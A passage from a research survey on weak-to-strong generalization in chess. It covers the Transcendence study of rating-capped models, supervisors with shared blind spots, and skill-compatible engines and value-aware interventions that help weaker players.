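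Even there, the accuracies are less impressive than the PGRs. With unfiltered labels, the largest OLMo2 student reached 38.3% accuracy and the largest Qwen3 student reached 38.1%. Their PGRs are 0.38 and 0.95 because the Qwen3 student had a much weaker supervisor and a much lower ceiling.

The 2026 supervisors were also undertrained. They saw only 10,000 solved puzzles, while Burns and colleagues gave their supervisors 50,000, as many as their students. These models begin to learn the task at about 10,000 puzzles, since Qwen3-4B solved 4% of the test puzzles after training on 5,000 correct labels and 28% after 10,000. With 50,000, the model used as the OLMo2 supervisor reaches 37.7%, slightly more than the 7B student that learned from the supervisor's unfiltered labels. Part of the PGR may therefore reflect the student making up for training that its supervisor missed, rather than weak-to-strong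 generalization. A better-trained supervisor would also have given better labels, so only a new experiment could show how much this matters.

The format of the puzzles also matters. In 2023, the models were given a list of moves, as in pretraining, and the larger ones could already play. In 2026, the prompt listed the pieces and their squares, and no untrained model solved any puzzles. Wrong labels can still teach such a student to answer with a move in the required notation, and perhaps which moves are legal. A student that already knows these things can benefit less from wrong labels and be harmed more by them.

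Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tested smaller gaps between supervisor and student than the 2023 experiments did. Qwen3-14B has about 23 times as many parameters as its supervisor, whereas the compute of the 2023 models differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. The newer experiments do not include the largest gaps, where plain training on chess did worst in 2023.

The amount of training may also have made a difference. A student that goes through the labels five times, as in 2023, has more opportunity to learn the supervisor's mistakes than one that goes through them once. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a related effect in linear regression, where a student with a limited number of labels lacks the information to reproduce its teacher exactly. LoRA is a less likely explanation, because Burns and colleagues tried it and found no improvement.

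Better pretraining might also explain Qwen3's high PGRs. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of copies of language models saved at different stages of pretraining. Only students from later stages surpassed their supervisors. But OLMo2 is also a recent family, so newer pretraining alone does not explain Qwen3's results.

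The Qwen3 supervisor's reported accuracy of 6.9% may also be too low. *Trust Functions* reports a Brier score of 0.113 for its trust function. This is the average squared difference between the trust score and the outcome (1 for a correct label, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. If 6.9% of the labels were correct, giving every label a score of 0.069 would produce a better Brier score, 0.064. But the trust function's scores were well calibrated and separated correct labels from wrong ones, so they should have beaten a constant score. These results are compatible only if considerably more than 6.9% of the labels in that test were correct. The researchers may have used a sample with extra correct labels, or the supervisor may have been more accurate than reported. If the supervisor was more accurate, the PGRs for unfiltered Qwen3 labels are too high.

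### Choosing among weak supervisors

The most accurate weak supervisor is not always the best one to train a student on. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows this for students whose predictions depend linearly on their labels, a simpler case than training a language model. Such a student inherits only the supervisor errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other.

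Burns and colleagues saw something similar when they made artificial labels for language tasks. When the share of wrong labels was the same, students largely overcame random errors but copied errors they could easily predict. Labels from two chess players with the same rating could therefore differ greatly in usefulness.

Li and Cai prove that, in general, determining which supervisor is better for a given student requires some correct labels, however many unlabelled problems are available. The number needed depends on the unresolved differences between the supervisors, not on the student's size, so comparing a few supervisors need not take many labels. In chess, an engine can provide them.

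Other methods determine during training how much to rely on each source of labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors while it learns the task. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a classifier that predicts whether the student can already answer a question correctly, and keeps the student's own answer if so. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, this method's PGR on three sets of questions was 0.65, 0.15 and 0.35, compared with 0.61, −0.11 and 0.27 for a method that encourages the student to be confident in its own answers. Keeping the student's own answers might have helped in the 2023 chess experiments, where weak labels sometimes made capable models worse.

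High PGRs on one benchmark may not carry over to other models and data. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods on a set of preferences between chatbot answers. The best method human researchers tuned had a PGR of 0.23, and the agents' best reached 0.97. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.75, kept the half of the weak labels that best fitted the student's internal representations. But another, with a PGR of 0.78, gave an improvement too small to distinguish from noise when Wen and colleagues tried it on a production-scale model.

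### Rated players as weak supervisors

The weak supervisors in the chess experiments were small language models, not weak chess players. Burns and colleagues suggested that later work could use labels from schoolchildren, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues list noisy human labels as a next step. No published study appears to have used real or simulated players of graded strength to label positions for a stronger pretrained model. *Transcendence* (2024) trained models on games by players below a rating cap, but those games were the models' main source of chess knowledge, not a way to bring out ability they already had.

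The closest study is *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022). It used Lichess endgames with only kings and pawns, from players rated 1000 to 2000, in five groups ordered by rating. The method assumes that each group follows the ideal policy to some degree ρ and otherwise picks an action at random:

π_group(a) = ρ π_ideal(a) + (1 − ρ) / (number of actions)

Training estimates the ideal policy and each group's ρ together, without using the ratings. The estimates of ρ rose with the groups' ratings, from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest, although the top two groups were almost tied. The study did not test how well the resulting policy played. Its assumption that mistakes are random also fits poorly with the evidence from Maia that players of similar strength share many wrong ideas.

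Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing data and models:

1. Simulated players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900 label the same set of puzzles. Tang and colleagues' Maia-2 can supply their moves, which researchers sample in proportion to its probabilities.
2. For each rating, a small language model that solves the same share of the puzzles also labels them. Another set of labels has the same accuracy, but every wrong label is a random legal move.
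3. The same strong model trains separately on each set of labels. A ceiling model trains on correct answers to the same puzzles, and researchers also test the strong model before any training.
4. Besides the PGR, researchers measure how often the student repeats the labeller's exact mistake, and how well it does on puzzles that are too hard for the labeller.

Because the labels are equally accurate, a difference in results would have to come from the kind of mistakes they contain. The existing results would overestimate how well human supervision works if students learned less from simulated players than from small models, and underestimate it if they learned more.

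Researchers could also use real players' moves as labels. They could train one student on 40,000 moves by a single prolific player and another on 40,000 moves by many players with the same rating. Comparing the two would show how readily a student picks up one person's habits.

Experiments could also vary the strong model's pretraining. Burns and colleagues' pretraining data included no games by players rated below 1800, which may have made a weak player's mistakes harder for their models to predict. A model pretrained on games from every level might identify its labels as those of a player rated 1100 and learn to play like that player. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that future models may be much better at imitating their supervisors, which is one of the main differences between their experiments and human supervision. Comparing models with the two kinds of pretraining would test the effect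 of this difference.

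## When does a model trained on weaker players' games surpass them?

The models that Burns and colleagues trained on weak labels had already learned chess from players rated 1800 or higher. The models in *Transcendence* learned only from weak players' games, and some of them still played better than any of those players.

The researchers trained transformers with 50 million parameters on Lichess games from January to October 2023. They capped the players' ratings at 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. (These models, named ChessFormer, are unrelated to the Chessformer architecture behind Maia-3.) Each model read the games as text and learned to predict the next character. The text contained the moves and the result, but no ratings, rules or picture of the board. A model could therefore produce illegal moves, and it lost the game if it failed to produce a legal one in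 five attempts.

To measure the models' strength, the researchers first needed opponents with known Lichess ratings. They had Stockfish, given a tenth of a second to calculate, play several hundred games on Lichess against three Maia bots. These games put Stockfish levels 1, 3 and 5 at 1552, 1842 and 2142, give or take about 50 points. Each rating-capped model then played 100 games against each level.

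The model capped at 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 when it almost always played its most probable move, and the model capped at 1300 reached about 1500 in the same way. The model capped at 1500 played only about as well as the players it learned from. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1000 would score about 4 points in 100 games against Stockfish's level 1, while a player rated 1450 would score about 36, a difference too large to be explained by luck.

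The idea for the study came from Maia. *Transcendence* notes that the Maia network trained on games by players rated 1100 to 1199 plays at around 1500. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues had already likened playing this network to playing a committee of such players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

### Why perfect imitation cannot beat the best teacher

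Suppose that k players contribute equally to the training data, and that player i chooses move a in position x with probability fᵢ(a|x). A model that imitates the data perfectly learns the average of their policies:

f̄(a|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(a|x)

Let R(f) be the average reward for playing according to policy f, such as the chance of winning after the move. The researchers say that a model f̂ "transcends" its teachers if it earns more than the best of them:

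R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

A model that perfectly imitates its teachers can't surpass the best of them, because its reward is the average of theirs. If one player finds the best move 30% of the time and another 50%, a model that imitates both equally finds it 40% of the time.

To surpass its best teacher, the model therefore has to depart from perfect imitation. The rating-capped models did so through the sampling temperature τ, a setting that changes how a model turns its probabilities p into a choice:

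p_τ(a) = p(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b p(b)^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it predicts for human players. As the temperature approaches 0, it always plays the most probable move. This is the move the players choose most often, so sampling at a low temperature amounts to a majority vote (strictly, a plurality, since the winning move may have less than half the votes).

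### Three players and their mistakes

If three players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time, and each plays a different wrong move the other 60%, their average policy gives the best move 40% and each wrong move 20%. If all three play the same wrong move, the average gives the best move 40% and the wrong move 60%. The table shows how often a model that has learned these averages plays the best move.

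| Temperature | Each player has a different error | All share one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.7% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

The players are equally accurate in both cases, but their vote is always right in one and always wrong in the other. A researcher who knew only their accuracy, or a rating based on it, could not tell which case applied.

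The model draws on more information than a single vote among players would provide. If the three players with different errors each named one move, with ties broken at random, they would choose the best move only about half the time. The model has learned how often people play each move, which is like polling the same players many times. It has to estimate most of these frequencies from similar positions, because after about move 15 nearly every position in the archive is unique.

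The researchers proved that low-temperature sampling beats the teachers in two idealised cases. In the first, a single player usually plays the best move but sometimes picks one at random. One teacher is enough because its errors differ from one occasion to the next. In the second, each player is perfect in one kind of position and plays at random elsewhere. With ten such players and 30 legal moves, the nine who don't know the position together give each move a probability of 3%, and the one who knows it raises the best move to 13%.

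Both proofs depend on the errors being random. If two of those nine players always chose the same wrong move, that move would get about 22% of the votes and win. Maia's success at predicting mistakes suggests that weak chess players often choose the same wrong move.

Voting also helps programs that are already strong. *Transcendence* cites earlier Go research in which varied teams of programs outperformed uniform teams, even when the uniform teams' members were individually stronger.

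### Gains in a few positions

To find out where the extra strength came from, the researchers analysed 100 games that the model capped at 1000 played at a temperature of 0.001 against Stockfish level 1. For each of the model's moves, they sampled 100 moves from it at a higher temperature and compared them using Stockfish's estimates of the winning chances.

| Temperature | Average winning chance after the move | Move was Stockfish's first choice | Move was in Stockfish's top five |
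|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 gained an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. A small share of positions had relatively large gains, sometimes above 5 points. Each gain is an average over 100 sampled moves, so a 5-point gain could mean that the lower temperature removed a one-in-eight chance of a 40-point blunder. In one of the study's examples, White has pinned a black rook to the queen, and Black loses heavily unless the rook moves to one particular square. As the temperature falls, the model's probability concentrates on that move.

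Weak players often lose by playing reasonably for most of the game and then making one serious mistake. If most players at that level would have seen the danger, a majority vote over their moves removes the mistake.

### Was a lack of diversity to blame?

The researchers attribute the failure of the model capped at 1500 to a lack of diversity in its training games. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 with random mistakes added, but that a player rated 1500 differs from one rated 2000 by more than random mistakes. Averaging can remove such mistakes, but it can't supply knowledge that none of the players have.

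They tested this by measuring how varied the players' choices were. From a million games in each dataset, they took the positions that had occurred more than 100 times, about 3,000 per dataset, and calculated the normalised entropy of the moves people played:

H = −Σₐ p(a) log₂ p(a) / log₂(number of legal moves)

H is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if they play every legal move equally often. With 30 legal moves, H is 0.39 for the three players with different errors and 0.20 for the three who make the same error. Average entropy was highest in the games capped at 1000 and lowest in those capped at 1500, as the explanation predicts.

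The evidence is weak, however. Positions that occur so often come mainly from openings and endgames, while many decisive mistakes happen in the middlegame. The measure also counts both a choice between two good openings and a choice between two blunders as diversity. A more direct test would check how often the most popular move at each rating is the best one.

The model's own limits might explain the result equally well. None of the three models ended up rated far above 1500, so perhaps a network of this size that plays from text alone cannot get much stronger with this training, no matter whose games it learns from. Training the same network on games by players rated 2000 would help to test this.

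The Maia networks also don't clearly show whether averaging stops working for stronger players. Anderson and colleagues report that all nine networks play above the ratings they were trained on, but Jacob and colleagues estimate that the network trained on 1900-rated players plays hundreds of points below 1900.

### Averaging out errors or drawing out knowledge

A student can also surpass its supervisor because it already has knowledge the supervisor lacks, which is what weak-to-strong training relies on. A high score alone does not show which of the two causes is responsible, but changes to an experiment affect them differently.

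Averaging many players' moves works on a model with no prior knowledge of the task, as the rating-capped models show. More data helps because the model can estimate more accurately how often people choose each move. Drawing out knowledge requires a model that already knows something about the task, and training it on more weak labels can make it worse.

Averaging also needs variation in the labels. Burns and colleagues used only the supervisor's most probable move for each chess puzzle, which removed its random slips and left mostly its consistent errors. The student might still have smoothed out some errors across similar puzzles, but it had no competing answers to the same puzzle to average.

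In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tried to separate what a student already knows from what it learns from its supervisor. Using 12 pairs of language models and 15 language tasks, they compared each student trained on its weaker supervisor's answers with a copy trained on correct answers. The student was right on 71.9% of the questions that the copy got right and the supervisor got wrong, which points to its own ability. It was right on 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the copy got wrong. Goel and colleagues credit the second figure to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, but some of it may be chance, since even two copies trained on correct answers would not fail on exactly the same questions.

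Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student.

### When supervisors share a blind spot

If every supervisor overlooks the same kind of threat, a student that improves only by averaging will overlook it too, and more consistently than any of its supervisors, as in the shared-error column above. Adding supervisors with the same blind spot will not help. Maia can predict about a quarter of terrible blunders in chess, and a vote among players of similar strength would probably repeat those.

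A student that already understands the threat has a better chance of avoiding its supervisors' mistake. It may keep playing the right move if training brings out its existing ability before it learns the mistake. But a shared blind spot produces predictable errors, and Burns and colleagues found that students tend to copy errors they can predict.

Disagreement among the supervisors does not reveal the blind spot either. Suppose three supervisors put White's winning chance at 60%, 70% and 80%. They could give these same answers if the true chance were 70% and their errors cancelled out, or if it were 40% and all three were far too optimistic. Li and Cai prove in general that comparing supervisors shows how their errors differ but not the error they have in common.

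Language models often share errors of this kind. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models was right.

Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of 130 language models became more similar as accuracy rose, even between models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend and also finds that models from the same developer share more errors. As models improve, a vote among them may therefore correct fewer of the mistakes that remain.

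### Teachers who know different things

A model can sometimes avoid a common misconception if the people who know better write about the subject more often. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to this case. They trained language models on paragraphs about a fictional world, written by simulated experts who each knew some facts about it and held false beliefs about others.

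The first experiment confirmed that voting works when errors are independent. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0.

They then gave the experts specialities and had them write more about what they knew. For example, a lawyer and a cryptographer might each be right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% in the other's. If each writes 80% of the text on their own field, a perfect imitator is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of the time in both fields. It surpasses both experts, who average 50% across the two fields, without any change in temperature. The earlier proof doesn't apply here because it assumed that every teacher contributes equally to every question. In the experiments, experts who each knew just 1% or 10% of the facts could produce a nearly perfect model, provided there were enough of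 them and they kept mostly to their specialities.

Chess players have less opportunity to do this, because they must move every turn whether or not they understand the position. But they choose their openings, so a model may learn an opening mainly from people who play it often.

Neither voting nor specialisation gives the model an answer that none of its teachers knew. *Transcendence* likewise does not present its own result as evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Abreu and colleagues tested for something closer to this by asking questions that required combining two facts from different experts, such as a person's birthplace from one and a fact about that place from another. The model answered 34% correctly, against 20% for a simple guessing rule, and more than 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step.

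## How should a strong system help a weaker player?

An engine's best move can be bad advice for a weaker player, who has to play on from the resulting position without help. Suppose move A wins 90% of the time with perfect follow-up but only 45% with this player's follow-up, while move B wins 75% with perfect follow-up and 60% with this player's. An engine would recommend A, but the player would win more often after B. Good advice therefore depends on how well this player would do from each position, which engines do not normally calculate.

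### Why the best line is hard to follow

An engine's evaluation rests on a principal variation, the sequence of best moves for both sides. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimated how likely players are to find such a sequence. In this model, the chance of choosing the best move over the second-best depends on the gap Δ between their evaluations and on Δ₀, the size of gap that the player can detect:

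p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/Δ₀))

Barthelemy's model sets Δ₀ at 100 centipawns for beginners and 10 for experts, both rough estimates from earlier research. If the best move is 30 centipawns better than the second-best at each of the next eight ply, an expert has a 68% chance of finding the whole sequence in this model, and a beginner has about a 1% chance. In positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship, the model gave beginners similarly low chances at nearly every stage of the game.

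The model shows that weaker players will soon leave the engine's line, but it doesn't show that this will hurt them, because it counts every second-best move as a failure, even one only a tenth of a pawn worse than the best. To know whether a position suits a player, an adviser has to predict how the player will continue and how the game will end.

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) found that making the adviser stronger is a poor substitute for this. The study paired the Maia network for players rated 1900 with a Leela network of about the same strength, both without search, against Stockfish. Whenever the two disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. Maia alone scored 0.40 points per game. With a separate copy of Stockfish as manager, the team scored 0.48 when the manager looked one ply ahead, and never more than 0.50 when it searched deeper, up to depth 15.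 At depth 15, this manager would have scored 0.94 if it had played the games itself.

Stockfish's evaluations assume that Stockfish will play the remaining moves, which is probably why the extra depth helped so little. A manager that learned from the results of the team's own games did better, scoring 0.54, although it received neither the rules of chess nor the two recommended moves. When Shoresh and Loewenstein used stronger Leela networks, Stockfish became the better manager, but with a still wider gap between the partners, neither manager improved on Leela alone.

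### Two team games

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built programs to work with weaker partners. They call a strong program skill-compatible if a weaker one can take over from its positions and still play well. They tested this in two games in which a strong "senior" and a weak "junior" control the same side.

In the tag-team game, a coin flip before every move decides whether the senior or the junior makes it, and the two cannot consult. In the "hand and brain" game, a popular chess variant, the senior is the brain and names a type of piece, such as a knight. The junior is the hand and chooses which knight to move and where. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said he often picked inferior moves as the brain because they suited a weaker hand better.

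The junior was the Maia network trained on players rated 1100. The opposing team had an identical junior, with Leela as its senior, in a version that plays at about 3050 Elo. Any consistent difference in results therefore came from the seniors. Hamade and colleagues designed three of them:

- The **tree agent** adds a Monte Carlo tree search to Maia itself. It looks for moves that turn out well if players rated 1100 make all the moves that follow, and it uses no strong engine.
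- The **expector** calculates an average over what its partner and opponents might do. In the tag-team game, it considers five candidate moves and simulates the next two ply for each of the four possible results of the coin flips, using a model of whoever would be moving. It then plays the move with the highest average winning chance, as estimated by Leela.
- The **attuned agent** is a copy of Leela with further training on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia. It learns from experience what tends to happen when a weak partner keeps taking over.

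In hand and brain, the expector averages over the moves that the hand might choose. Suppose that one knight move would give an 80% chance of winning, but a hand told to move a knight finds it only 30% of the time and otherwise plays a knight move that gives 40%. Naming the knight then gives an average winning chance of 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52%. If every likely bishop move gives 60%, the expector names the bishop, while Leela names the knight.

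The table gives each senior's share of the points against the team led by Leela, and its share when it played Leela alone at ordinary chess.

| Senior | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned agent | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

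All three agents did better than Leela when paired with the weak partner, but lost heavily to Leela on their own. By the Elo formula, a 60% score corresponds to a lead of about 70 points, and the tree agent's 0.5% score to a deficit of about 900. Being weaker than Leela is not enough to make a good partner, though, since Maia did badly as the senior partner in both games.

Leela's guidance was still much better than none. Maia scored only 40% when it played without a brain against a team of Leela and Maia. So an engine's preferred moves can help a weak player a lot, though moves chosen with that player in mind help more.

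### Helping partners and tricking opponents

To see how the agents won, Hamade and colleagues measured win-probability loss, the drop in winning chances that each move causes. In the tag-team games, the expector lost an average of 1.37 percentage points per move and the opposing Leela lost 1.16. The expector's junior lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's lost 4.21. On average, the expector's own moves were about 0.2 points worse than Leela's, but its junior's moves were about 0.8 points better than those of Leela's junior.

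The juniors were copies of the same network, so this difference must come from the positions they faced. An agent could give its own junior better positions (helping) or the opposing junior worse ones (tricking). Hamade and colleagues compared the moves juniors made soon after a senior had moved with those they made soon after a junior had moved.

The expector did a lot to trick the opposing junior and to help its own. Its moves raised the opposing junior's loss on the next move by 1.38 points, while Leela's moves had no such effect. The expector's moves also lowered its partner's loss on the following turn, by 1.88 points if Leela moved in between and by 0.61 if Leela's junior did. The attuned agent tricked opponents slightly but gave no more immediate help than Leela. It and the tree agent gained more by gradually steering the game towards positions that suited their own juniors better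 than the opposing juniors.

Hamade and colleagues also built one version of the expector that only tricked the weak opponent and another that only helped the weak partner. The tricking version scored 62.5% and the helping version 57.0%, compared with 66.5% for the full agent, so tricking contributed more than helping. They suspect that tricking is easier because the opponent moves next, whereas a plan to help the partner still has to work after the opponent's reply. Only the helping part would be useful in a task without an opponent, so the headline result overstates how much a partner gains from the senior's help.

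The hand-and-brain results support the same conclusion. The tree agent had the highest score, but its choice of piece made its hand's moves about 0.2 points worse than those Maia would have played unguided. Its advantage came partly from larger mistakes by its opponents. When it redirected the hand to a move of its own choosing, the opponents lost 4.8 points on their next move, compared with 3.8 after similar corrections by Leela. Only the expector improved its hand's moves on average, by about 0.3 points.

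### When the partner is not the one expected

An adviser rarely knows exactly how strong its partner is, so Hamade and colleagues also tested each agent with a junior it wasn't designed for. Agents designed for the 1900-rated Maia still beat Leela's team in both games when paired with the 1100-rated one. Agents designed for the 1100-rated Maia did worse with the 1900-rated one, and three of the six pairings lost. The tree agent fell to 41.5% in the tag-team game, and the attuned agent fell to 37.5% in hand and brain.

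It seems safer to overestimate the players than to underestimate them. Hamade and colleagues suggest that an agent designed around 1100-rated players takes more risks to set traps, which backfire when the opposing junior sees through them. An agent designed around stronger players misses some chances to trick a weak opponent but avoids this problem.

Individual differences matter as well as ratings. The researchers tested the expector with 23 juniors, each imitating one real player rated between 1400 and 1900. The expector modelled each junior only as a typical player of about the same rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it won by a statistically significant margin with 18 of the 23. For two other players, the researchers compared this approach with an expector that used a model of the specific player. The score rose from 57% to 68% for one and from 53% to 66.5% for the other, so most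 of the advantage in these two cases came from modelling the individual player.

The expector could do harm when its partner made an unfamiliar kind of mistake. Hamade and colleagues weakened Stockfish to about the strength of Maia 1100 and used it as the junior. The expector that modelled Maia scored 44%, worse than Leela, while one that modelled the weakened Stockfish scored 55%. Knowing the junior's rating was not enough, because the two juniors were about equally strong but played quite differently.

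### Giving people fewer choices

Hamade and colleagues did not test their agents with people. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 chess club members with ratings from 400 to 2200 played hand and brain with a Maia partner set to a rating of 1500. They could choose to be the hand or the brain at every turn, and chose each role about half the time.

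As the hand, several players liked having fewer moves to consider, especially in the opening or when short of time. But they could tell little about their partner's plan from the name of a piece. One player wondered whether the choice of piece had "some deeper reasoning" they had missed, and another began second-guessing their own moves. After some strange moves, one player became convinced that their partner, Maia, was playing badly on purpose, which it does not do. Average trust was 3 on a scale from 0 to 6.

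A simulated junior has none of these reactions. It chooses among the permitted moves as it would have anyway, without trying to work out why the brain named that piece. But the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a skill-compatible partner, because this Maia did not adapt to them and was weaker than some of them.

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested a more flexible way to limit choices. Their 1,600 participants played a game in which they had to contain a wildfire by choosing which burning tile to deal with next. An AI agent scored every option from 0 to 1, and the participant could choose only from those that satisfied

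score + W ≥ best score − ε

W is a small random bonus, and ε controls how much freedom the person has. Every option is available at ε = 1, but at ε = 0, with little randomness, the person can only follow the AI.

Participants did best at an intermediate setting, where they scored about 30% higher than people playing without help and over 2% higher than the AI agent alone. Straitouri and colleagues also devised an algorithm that finds a good value of ε by trying different settings and concentrating on those that work best. It needs no model of how people make decisions, only enough games to compare the settings. A chess version could offer a beginner all moves within some distance of the best one and adjust that distance based on the beginner's results. This would prevent blunders, but the permitted moves could still lead to positions that only an engine can handle.

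### When to step in, and with which move

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, studied an assistant that can replace a limited number of the player's moves. Let V_H(s) be the expected result from position s if the player continues unaided. Let Q_H(s,a) be the expected result if the assistant makes move a and the player then continues unaided. The gain from stepping in is

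Δ(s,a) = Q_H(s,a) − V_H(s)

If the assistant can step in only once, it should play the move with the highest Q_H, in the position where that move brings the largest gain.

In the opening example, Q_H is 45% for move A and 60% for move B. Suppose the player would choose A 30% of the time, B 20% of the time, and a third move, with a Q_H of 40%, the remaining 50%. Then V_H is 0.3 × 45% + 0.2 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 45.5%. Playing B for the player gains 14.5 percentage points. Playing A, the engine's choice, loses half a point, so letting the player choose would be better than playing A.

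During a game, the assistant does not know which positions will arise later, so it has to decide whether to use its one move now or wait for a better opportunity. If it can step in several times, Q_H is no longer exact, because the player will get more help later. Narayanan and colleagues still use Q_H as an approximation, and the assistant steps in whenever the gain exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold makes it step in less often.

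They estimated these quantities by training a Leela network on 256 million positions from human blitz games, with the players' ratings as an input. They used its predicted moves as the player's policy and its predicted results as V_H, then derived Q_H from V_H.

The first experiment tested single interventions in 500,000 positions, 100,000 at each of five ratings from 800 to 2400. After each intervention, the network played the rest of the game 64 times, moving for both sides at the player's rating. The value-aware move won more often than Stockfish's at every rating. The difference was over 2 percentage points at 800 and about 0.3 at 2400, because stronger players follow up Stockfish's move better.

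This simulation does not test the method independently, because the same network chose the value-aware moves and played out the games. Those moves were bound to do well as long as the network's predicted results matched its own play. The network also chose the opponent's moves, so the method favours moves that a typical opponent answers badly as well as moves that the player can follow up. As with the expector, some of the benefit may come from tricking the opponent.

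In simulated full games, value-aware moves beat Stockfish's when the assistant seldom stepped in. They remained better when the assistant made up to half of the moves for players rated 800, but only up to about 5% of the moves for players rated 2400. When the assistant helps more often, the player no longer has to handle most of the difficult positions alone, and Stockfish's stronger moves become the better choice.

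### The test with human players

Narayanan and colleagues then recruited 20 players, who played 600 games in total. With randomly chosen positions, they might have needed tens of thousands of games to detect such small differences. They therefore used 100 positions in which the network predicted that the value-aware move would do at least 20 points better than both Stockfish's move and the player's usual choices.

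Each game began just after the move under test, which was a human move, Stockfish's move or the value-aware move. The participant then played on against the network set to the rating for that position, with three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move. Each participant played ten games with each kind of move.

Below a rating of 2000, players won significantly more often after the value-aware move than after either alternative. At the lowest level, the advantage over Stockfish's move was more than 35 points. The advantage disappeared among players rated 2000 to 2400, although the network had predicted at least 20 points there too. That group had only seven players and about 70 games for each kind of move, so a difference of a few points could have gone unnoticed, but a 20-point difference would probably have been visible.

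The results are good evidence that the engine's best move can be the wrong help for real players of low and medium strength. They do not show how often this happens, because Narayanan and colleagues chose positions that favoured their method. The small average differences in the simulation suggest that the assistant's choice between the two moves matters little in most positions.

Participants also could not refuse the advice, since the move was already on the board when they started. In practice, a player may reject a move that looks odd, or accept it without understanding what to do next. The opponent was also the network that helped choose the moves, so its predictable mistakes may have increased the benefit. Repeating the study with human opponents would show how much of the gain remains.

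### How much are a few engine moves worth?

Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, measured the value of occasional help to estimate how much chess cheats can gain. Two copies of Stockfish set to a rating of 1500 played each other, and a copy at full strength, rated 3190, could replace a few of White's moves. Without help, White averaged about 0.51 points per game. The table gives White's average with help, over a million games per entry.

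| Maximum number of engine moves | Random timing | Fixed thresholds | Now or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.84 | not tested |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.91 | not tested |

One engine move at a random moment made no difference, and five raised the average score only to 0.59. With fixed thresholds, the helper stepped in when its move improved White's expected score by more than a set amount over the moves White was likely to play. The best threshold for a single intervention was about 0.2 points. With three interventions available, the thresholds rose from 0.13 for the first to 0.19 for the last, so the helper became more selective as it had fewer left.

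The "now or later" rule did better still. It estimates how much an engine move would improve the final result if the two weak players then finished the game, and compares this with the best opportunity likely to come later. Two moves chosen this way were worth almost as much as three chosen with thresholds. Four moves chosen with thresholds gave an average score of 0.91, which is what the Elo formula predicts for a player rated 400 points above the opponent.

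If an assistant can step in only once, its timing may therefore matter much more than adapting the move to the player. In Keren's games, good timing added almost 0.2 points to the value of a single engine move. In the random positions that Narayanan and colleagues simulated, replacing Stockfish's move with the value-aware one raised the win rate by at most 0.025. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different players and measures.

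People would probably gain less than Keren's weakened engines did, because they are worse at converting an advantage into a win. When White had an expected score of 0.75 at move 30, the engines averaged 0.81, but Lichess players of about the same rating averaged 0.64. Keren subtracts 0.08 to allow for this, which leaves 0.63 for one well-timed move. A single correction is crude, because the gap between engines and people varied from 0.02 to 0.17 depending on the position and the stage of the game. The helper in these games always played the engine's own choice, and choosing moves that people can follow up might close part of the gap.

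## Do people and engines together outplay engines alone, and what do people learn?

An assistant can greatly improve a weak player's results while the pair still plays worse than the assistant would alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, define two measures that keep these questions apart. If P(H) is the human's score, P(A) the machine's and P(H+A) the team's, then

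augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

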